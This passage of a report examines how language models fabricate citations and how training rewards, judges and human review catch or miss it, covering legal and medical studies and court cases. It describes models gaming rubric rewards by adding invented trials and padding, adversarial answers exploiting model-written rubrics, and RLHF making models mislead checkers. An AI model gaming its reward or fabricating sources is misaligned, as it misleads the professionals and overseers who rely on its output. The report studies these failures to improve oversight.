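| GPT-4o | 11.7% (12 of 103) | 11.5% (16 of 139) | 10.2% (17 of 166) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% (21 of 144) | 17.6% (53 of 301) | 5.1% (18 of 356) |

o3's rate fell by about 12 percentage points in all. Adding the sample answers accounts for 4 of these and adding the statutes for the other 8. The statutes also went with a large fall for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o made one more false reference with the statutes than without them, and its rate fell only because it cited more real law.

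Even with the right statutes in the prompt, o3 made six false references per answer. Many of these were probably references to precedents, since the researchers had added only statutes. Across all models and conditions, 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. o3's legal arguments also didn't improve much. Law professors scored its answers at 29.4 out of 100 without the statutes and 30.5 with them, although Claude 3 Opus rose from 30.4 to 37.1.

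These figures mostly leave out support errors. The graduate flagged a bare citation if it didn't match a real law or case, and a quotation if it contradicted its source, so a real article cited for the wrong point could pass. Only one person did the labelling, and the models are now old. The set-up was also close to ideal, because a person had already found the right statutes. A research tool has to find the statutes itself, and Magesh and colleagues traced almost half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations partly to poor searching.

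### From expert judgments to a reward

Putting the right text in a prompt has no lasting effect on a model, so someone has to supply the text each time. Training changes the model itself, but it takes thousands of scored answers, far more than specialists can read. Developers therefore use a model to score answers by the specialists' standards.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard describe the procedure most clearly in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). Their model rewrites a user's question into a better search query.

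1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found answer the original question. They also explain each grade.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question.
3. They put the rubric into a prompt for a model judge and compare its scores with the experts' grades.
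4. In training, the model writes eight versions of each query. The judge scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the group's average.

In step 4, the researchers combine the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. The judge does not change during training, so 100 graded examples can guide training on about 79,000 questions.

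A graded score also gives the model more to learn from than a right-or-wrong reward. If a model succeeds one time in ten and makes eight attempts at each question, all eight will fail on 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of questions. With a right-or-wrong reward, those eight attempts get the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A rubric can still score some failed attempts higher than others.

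Bansal and colleagues report gains of up to 6% in how often the top three search results contained the answer. That result measures search quality rather than fabrication, and it comes from general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones. Their check of the judge is also weak because it used the same sample that the rubric came from.

### How an invented detail can raise the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific answers in a similar way. In one version of their method, the reward is a weighted sum:

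*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

As in HealthBench's formula, *w*ⱼ is a criterion's weight and *z*ⱼ shows whether the answer meets it. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Warnings have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault.

Suppose someone asks a model whether compression stockings help with aching varicose veins. One answer says that they can, and explains when to see a doctor. A second answer adds a sentence about a trial the model made up, supposedly run in 2019 with 412 patients, in which pain fell by 43%.

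| Criterion | Weight | Without the trial | With the invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that stockings can ease the aching | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says how large the benefit is | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions a supporting study | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.7/2.7 = 0.63 | 2.7/2.7 = 1.00 |

Training on this reward would encourage the model to invent trials. Adding the criterion "makes no unsupported claims" with the usual weight for a warning, 0.9, does not change that. The answer without the trial scores 2.6/3.6 = 0.72, and the one with it scores 2.7/3.6 = 0.75, because inventing the trial gains 1.0 point and loses only 0.9. If the new criterion has a weight of 1.5, the scores are 3.2/4.2 = 0.76 and 2.7/4.2 = 0.64, so inventing the trial lowers the reward.

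This assumes that the judge always recognises the invention. Suppose it does so with probability *q*, and wrongly flags the sound answer with probability *f*. If the invention earns *g* on the other criteria, a penalty of weight *w* makes the sound answer better on average only when

*w*(*q* − *f*) > *g*.

With *q* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 1.0, the penalty's weight must exceed 2, twice the weight of an essential criterion. If the penalty is too small, guessing is still worthwhile, as with Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers.

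Rubrics in use give such penalties little weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of model-written rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or check whether claims are true had 8.6%. In the physician-written HealthBench rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

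### What models learn from these rewards

In reward hacking, a model learns to score well without doing what its developers intended. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. One model judged the answers to supply the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just started to credit was rejected by the whole panel. With a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training run. This judge often gave credit to answers that contained only one of two required points or merely touched on the right topic. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

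A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

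Rubric training may not reduce fabrication, since here factual correctness got worse while the reward rose. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of models, no specialist or librarian looked up the claims, and the researchers trained only one model per configuration.

The weighted sum seems to cause part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' consensus criteria for that case. One was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

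To see why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recalculated the reward. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for a missing decision with easy additions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes giving credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score.

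Judges also give credit for content that is not there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge counted the criterion as met.

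### Rewards that count unsupported claims

A rubric reward measures something like recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer covers. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of precision. A model judge splits each answer into sentences, and precision is the share of sentences it judges both factually correct and necessary under the rubric. The reward, called FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals F1 when both have the same weight.

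They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical questions from *RubricHub*. GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training, graded the results:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Usual rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Usual reward plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

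One of the two general criteria in the third row required every claim to be correct and supported, "with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". This criterion made little difference, probably because it was one among many, so a model could fail it on every question and still get most of the reward. Checking each sentence worked much better. With the usual reward, answers became almost four times as long as the untrained model's, compared with about one and a half times as long with FORK.

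FORK could still reward a fabrication. Suppose the answer about compression stockings has four sentences, all correct and necessary. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.63, so its F1 is 0.77. Adding one sentence about the invented trial lowers precision to 0.8 but raises recall to 1, because recall measures only whether the content is present. F1 rises to 2 × 0.8 × 1/1.8 = 0.89, even though the judge recognises the added sentence as false.

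Fan and Yoon's reward closes this gap. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The invented trial has no support, so the answer would score zero on the criteria for the size of the benefit and the supporting study, and its reward would be no higher than 0.63. The total reward also cannot exceed a score for how well the evidence supports all the claims in the answer. A model cannot offset this limit by adding more material, as it could with a deduction. The reward still depends on a judge that can tell a real trial from a plausible fake.

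Models trained with this reward were 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a test of questions about research abstracts, than models trained by the same method with an ordinary judge. Several parts of the method changed at once, including the wording and weights of the criteria, so it is unclear how much the support score contributed to the gain. PubMedQA accuracy also does not measure how often a model fabricates.

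The evidence for penalties is mixed. *RubricHub* reports that a model trained only on positive criteria scored higher on HealthBench than one also trained with penalties. But HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include, so it is a poor test of whether penalties prevent fabrication.

None of the studies here shows, by looking up claims or having people count fabrications, that a model fabricated less after training. Ryu and colleagues come closest because they used different graders for training and evaluation, but their precision figure doesn't separate false sentences from unnecessary ones. They also report that FORK's answers scored 0.76 points higher for factual correctness, on the same scale from 1 to 7, than those of models trained on the usual rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on the usual rewards lowered factual correctness by 0.85 points, so FORK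 may have done little more than avoid that loss.

### When a rubric rewards a false answer

Models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments because specialists' time is expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether such rubrics can be trusted on questions that cannot be answered from the evidence.

Each of their 169 tasks consists of a few documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion. The documents may contain too little evidence, contradict one another or refute the question's premise. A hidden "certificate" lists what an honest answer has to acknowledge and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

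1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Nothing in its prompt mentions that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer that will score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5, now acting as a verifier, checks whether the attacking answer violates the certificate.

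Qin and colleagues call a rubric exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task requires a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. According to the documents, which come from a 2022 review, there were no trials on preventing infection, and the evidence about hospital patients was very uncertain. Claude Sonnet's rubric awarded 15 points for giving a number, 15 for expressing no uncertainty and 20 for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents provide no basis for an estimate, scored 36. A lack of trials does not show that a drug has no effect, and someone who reviews clinical evidence for a living would probably reject the 0.0% criterion.

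Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks and repeated the test on 45 hard ones. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for five of the models and for two comparison rubrics.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
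| One general rubric that favours decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Each task's certificate | – | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed on the hard tasks at least as often as the crude general rubric did. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker which false claim to make.

Rubrics based on the certificates failed on none of the 45 tasks. The fair comparison is with the failure rates of 36% to 98% in the same column, because the researchers chose tasks that at least two of three earlier models had failed. Even that comparison favors the certificates, since the same document supplied both the rubric and the verifier's standard. With so few tasks, a true failure rate of up to about 6% would also be compatible with the result. The research team, rather than specialists, drafted the certificates from published sources and checked them with an automated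 audit, and one author then inspected them all. The result therefore supports spelling out what the evidence allows, which specialists are well placed to do, but it doesn't measure what specialists would add.

Asking the model for a careful rubric was not enough. When the prompt included a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

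All these rates depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, with attacking answers from GPT-5.5, and changed nothing but the model that checked the answers against the certificates:

| Verifier | Rubrics exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 answers, and the other two verifiers flagged all of them too. At least one of those two also flagged 21 more, and nobody has settled which verifiers were right about these. One of the researchers had earlier judged 40 different answers and agreed with Claude Opus 5 on 38. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, and the researchers found that these did conflict with the written certificates. The published range of 8% to 26% therefore reflects one verifier's verdicts, and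 another could well have produced much higher figures. Specialists could narrow the uncertainty by judging the 21 disputed answers, which would take a few hours.

The attacks also show what a determined opponent can do, which differs from what happens in training. In a gentler test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each question. None of its answers was honest on five of the tasks, but on the other 13, the answer that scored highest under a model-written rubric was always honest. Such a rubric can be good enough to choose among ordinary answers and still fail once a model has learned its weaknesses. Qin and colleagues did not train a model on their rubrics, but the rising rate of undeserved credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggests that models do learn such weaknesses.

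### Criteria from experts and from models

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of rubrics written by experts and rubrics written by models as rewards. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, changing only the training signal, and tested each version on 1,000 other conversations.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
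| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did 2.8 points better than those a model wrote unaided. When the model had a reference answer, its rubrics did 1.1 points better than the physicians', even though the test itself uses physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues treat the physicians' rubrics and the reference-based ones as comparable, which is sensible for a gap that small with no margin of error. Expert knowledge appears to help, but experts do not have to supply it as a list of criteria. A specialist who writes or approves one good answer may give a model enough to derive the criteria, and this probably takes less time.

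Experts' criteria have a clearer advantage for judging answers than for training a model. In *RubricBench* (2026), a judge did better with a few human-written criteria than with full sets of model-written ones, and extra computing did not close the gap. With GPT-4o-mini, drawing 32 rubrics per question instead of 4 lowered the judge's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%. The additional criteria mostly added noise and did not supply what was missing.

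*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written medical rubrics captured the general intent of human-written ones but missed clinically grounded details. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to human-written ones than additional training did. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that can also create rubrics from experts' notes, their criticisms of particular answers, or a few sample rubrics. These methods get more use out of a small amount of expert work. But resembling a human rubric is useful only if the human rubric is good, and HealthBench's rubrics miss many invented details.

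Having experts help with the criteria doesn't guarantee more accurate answers either. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Style, phrasing and format improved most, and some factual criteria remained unmet. The prompts tested how well the model followed instructions, so the results are weak evidence about medicine or law. Running the judge for the whole experiment cost about $12, which suggests that experts' time is the main expense in projects like this.

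### Whether physician feedback improved ChatGPT

OpenAI has 700,000 physician reviews, far more expert feedback than any of these studies had. Ophthalmology Times reports that hundreds of physician advisers also helped develop ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models behind its product for hospitals were built for health care and evaluated through physician-led testing (Axios, *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026).

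This feedback could plausibly have shaped the models' training, and OpenAI does turn physicians' comments into rubrics. But reviewing and testing a model are different from training it, and the number of reviews is not evidence of their effect. A developer could collect 700,000 comments and use them only to decide which version to release, which would be worthwhile but would not teach a model to fabricate less.

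The best-known comparison does not isolate the effect of physician feedback. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* cites the 11-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over GPT-5.4 alone on HealthBench Professional. ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4, so any physician feedback in the model's training would have benefited both. The lead more likely reflects what the product adds around the model, such as access to medical sources. Comparing GPT-5.4 with an older model would not isolate the effect either, because many other things changed between them.

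To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions, with physicians' feedback as the only difference. Reviewers would then look up each answer's references and check its claims against the sources, without knowing which copy wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment has the right design, but it measures the outcome with a rubric score.

The measurement would be practical. If one copy fabricated 5% of its references and the other 3%, checking about 1,500 references from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fabricated references tend to occur together in the same answers, so a careful study would need somewhat more references. At five minutes each, looking up 3,000 references would take 250 hours. Physicians would still have to check whether the real sources support the claims.

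## How well professionals catch fabrications at work

When a model fabricates despite its training, the last safeguard is the person who signs the document. Courts keep the best record of how this safeguard fails, because judges write decisions about the failures. Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Demir reports that it held 2,203 cases in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by 23 November.

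In nearly all of these cases, a later reader caught something the filer had missed or never checked. The database therefore shows that the first check often fails. It doesn't show how many fabrications go undetected, because a judge who unknowingly relies on an invented case won't write a decision identifying it as fabricated.

Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 (59%) involved filings by people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved filings by lawyers, close to the 60–40 split that UNC Law Library reported in June. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

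Lawyers account for a smaller share in the UK, 18% of the 100 entries in a collection by the barrister Matthew Lee (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). We can't tell from these shares which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many documents each group writes with AI.

### Whether the number of cases is still growing

Liu and colleagues describe a steady rise in filings with fabricated citations. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", and credited better models for a recent decline. He develops a citation checker, so he has no commercial reason to play down the problem.

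The two views rest on different ways of counting:

| Date of decision | New cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 944 | 944 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 | 1,406 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 | 1,841 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 | 2,217 |
| October to 23 November 2026 | 117 | 2,334 |

Liu and colleagues plot the running total of cases, which can only go up. They also compare whole years, and 2026 already has more cases than all earlier years combined. Charlotin looks at new cases per quarter, which fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third.

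The fall is probably real, though smaller than it looks. Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, so the latest quarters are the least complete, and the last quarter's figure is too recent to mean much. Demir's October count included 1,264 cases from 2026. By late November there were 1,273 from the first three quarters alone, so Charlotin must have added at least nine older decisions in between. The third quarter would need 86 more to match the first.

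Other countries show no such decline yet. In Canada, a separate database contains 104 decisions from 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Lee's UK collection grew from 76 entries in early September to 100 in late October, although it includes suspected and disputed cases.

Some evidence supports Charlotin's explanation. Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts that had exposed odd behaviour in earlier models. The newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. But many people still use older models, and legal citations may not follow the same pattern.

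Another possibility is that the remaining errors are harder to notice. In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 cases Demir cites, someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. If filers cited fewer nonexistent authorities but more real ones that don't support their claims, the number of recorded cases could fall while the number of errors stayed the same.

### How a large firm's checks failed

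In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, as Legal Cheek (2026) reports. On 18 April a senior partner apologised to the judge.

Sullivan & Cromwell had policies and training requirements for the use of AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm admitted that it had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations (Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026)). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review before filing also missed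 the errors. A search for each citation should have exposed the nonexistent case. The firm had a rule and the expertise to apply it, but it lacked a step that someone had to complete before the motion could be filed.

The check by the opposing side, Boies Schiller, was the one that caught the errors. The firm had a strong reason to doubt every line of the motion and a client to pay for the time. A hospital note or a research summary has no opposing side, so similar errors there could go unnoticed for much longer.

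Judges sometimes miss fabrications in their own orders. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose restraining order cited a nonexistent appellate decision, quoted invented legislative text, and relied on statements from people who do not exist. A law clerk had drafted the order with an AI tool, and the judge's court said the draft should never have become public, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

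### Why a low error rate is still a burden

If a model fabricates each citation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table uses the lowest and the latest rates that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT models:

| Citations in the document | Rate of 1.23% | Rate of 6.57% |
|---|---|---|
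| 10 | 12% | 49% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% |
| 60 | 52% | 98% |

The share of citations that are fabricated would have to fall to about 0.17%, a seventh of the lowest rate here, for 95% of briefs with 30 citations to contain no fabrications.

Fabrications tend to cluster, because a document on an obscure topic is likely to contain several. As a result, fewer documents contain fabrications, but each affected document contains more of them. In an audit of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computing, Topaz and colleagues found 1,135 suspect references. More than a third of these were in 27 papers, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026).

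A lower fabrication rate does not shorten the review, since the reviewer still has to check every citation. At five minutes each, 30 citations take two and a half hours. The reviewer finds a fabrication about every 75 minutes at a rate of 6.57%, and almost every seven hours at 1.23%. As models improve, reviewers get less practice at finding fabrications and more reason to think checking is pointless.

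Peer reviewers face an extreme version of this problem. In the same audit, one in 435 papers from early 2026 had a suspect reference. At that rate, a scientist who reviews ten papers a year would see such a paper about once every 43 years. The rate is probably higher among submitted manuscripts, because some are caught before publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 in four large archives contain 146,932 invented references, and concludes that journals and preprint moderators catch only a fraction.

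### When doctors receive wrong advice

Reviewers may also be too willing to believe what they read. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

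The doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors planted in three of the six cases did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points.

The training did not fully protect the doctors from flawed recommendations, but the trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the training helped. The trial was also small, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. Real advice is wrong less often, so doctors would have less reason to be suspicious of it.

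An earlier randomised study had a similar result with a different kind of AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Explanations may not help much if readers cannot judge their quality.

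Experience only partly protects professionals from accepting wrong AI output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

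All three experiments concern wrong medical judgements rather than invented sources, and a doctor cannot look up the right diagnosis in a database. They are therefore better evidence about support errors and clinical claims than about nonexistent papers. Reviewers may behave differently when they know a search will answer the question and they run it.

One countermeasure is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. With these designs, participants followed wrong advice less often than when they received advice with explanations, but they liked the designs less. A hospital that adopted such a design would therefore have to make sure busy staff still decided first.

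### Look-ups, passages and critiques

The easiest way to help a reviewer is with a look-up tool. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that CourtListener's tool can check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection. A person then has to search elsewhere for any citations the tool cannot find.

Asking another chatbot to review a document does not replace checking it yourself. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The court entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

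Look-ups can also miss one of the eight kinds of legal hallucination that Lee lists in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, in which a genuine article or judgment cites an invented case. Someone who relies on the genuine source may then pass the false authority on, and a search for that source finds nothing wrong.

To catch support errors, a reviewer needs the relevant passage. A link to the exact paragraph lets the reviewer compare it with the claim in a minute or two. With only a link to a 40-page opinion, the reviewer must first find the passage, which is most of the work. The doctors who checked GPT-4's consultation notes for Asgari and colleagues had a screen that pointed them to relevant passages, but the study did not measure how much it helped.

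Retrieved passages may be safer than model-written explanations for checking claims. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge factual claims with the help of either retrieved passages or ChatGPT's explanations. Workers with explanations were faster than those with passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. However, a retrieval program can choose a passage that appears to support a claim and leave out the exception in the next paragraph.

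*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI system for writing critiques, which are written lists of possible faults in an answer. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. The model learned to write similar descriptions, and other contractors compared its critiques with human ones.

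On code with naturally occurring errors, the contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

Code is easier to check because a reviewer can run it to see whether a reported bug is real. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts had no equivalent test, so they may have changed some verdicts because the comments they read were persuasive, not because they had better evidence.

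Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models no more accurate, but people with a few minutes to check each answer became more likely to accept a wrong one. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming tasks.

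One way to limit this is to have two models argue opposite sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they were not allowed to read. Two models defended different answers, and a program marked each quotation that matched the story word for word. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. They could trust the marked quotations even from the model defending the wrong answer. But each question had one right answer, and one of the models always defended it. Debate won't expose a false claim about a drug if both models make the same mistake.

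### Reviewing a model that scores higher than the reviewer

Recent models outscore physicians and lawyers on some tests of written answers, so it is unclear what a specialist's review still adds. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 therefore helped the physicians little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

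Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People and an AI system together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the system was better.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a specialist on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the questions, and the model will be right in about 69% of those disagreements. If the specialist always overrules the model, accuracy drops to 80%. If the specialist investigates each disagreement and settles it correctly, accuracy rises to 98%, because the only remaining errors are on questions that both got wrong.

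The specialist's review is still useful despite the lower score, but a disagreement should lead to a check of the evidence rather than an automatic veto. Real gains would be smaller, because people and models share some misconceptions and the evidence does not settle every dispute. The gain also disappears if the specialist sees the model's answer first and adopts it.

Specialists can make many checks without being better than the model at the whole task. A physician who would not have thought of a rare diagnosis can still see that the cited trial studied children and the patient is 70. A lawyer can confirm that a quotation comes from the dissent. Specialists may also know facts that the user never gave the model, such as what the client is willing to concede. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.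 Looking up the citations would not reveal those mistakes, because every cited case can be real.

Specialists are least able to verify a long judgement that depends on many sources, such as a review of 200 papers. They can check a sample of the claims, but even if those are all correct, the conclusion may not follow. They may also reject a correct conclusion if the model used evidence they don't know about.

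### Dividing the work

The evidence favours giving programs the checks that cover every item, and giving specialists the ones that depend on meaning:

1. **Look up everything before anyone reads.** A program searches for every citation and compares every quotation with its source. A clerk or librarian searches for whatever the program cannot find.
2. **Put the passage beside the claim.** The specialist reads the two together and records a verdict before seeing any model's opinion. They start with the claims on which the argument or treatment depends.
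3. **Then bring in a model's objections.** The specialist tests each one against the source, and does not accept it just because it is well written.
4. **Keep time for what nobody can look up.** This includes missing facts about the patient or client, and exceptions that the document leaves out.
5. **Block the document until someone has completed the checks.** Sullivan & Cromwell's policies did not help when people failed to follow them.

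Nobody has tested the full sequence in a working hospital or law firm, but it would probably save time. If a program finds 27 of a brief's 30 citations, a clerk needs 15 minutes to search for the other three, compared with two and a half hours for all 30. A lawyer could spend the time saved on 13 of the cited passages, at ten minutes each.

A firm could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in internal drafts and removing them before the drafts leave the office. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the firm could estimate their recall at 80%, give or take about 11 points. It should report support errors separately, because reviewers who catch every invented case may still miss most of the real cases that a brief misdescribes.

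## Who runs the tests, who pays, and who can see the data

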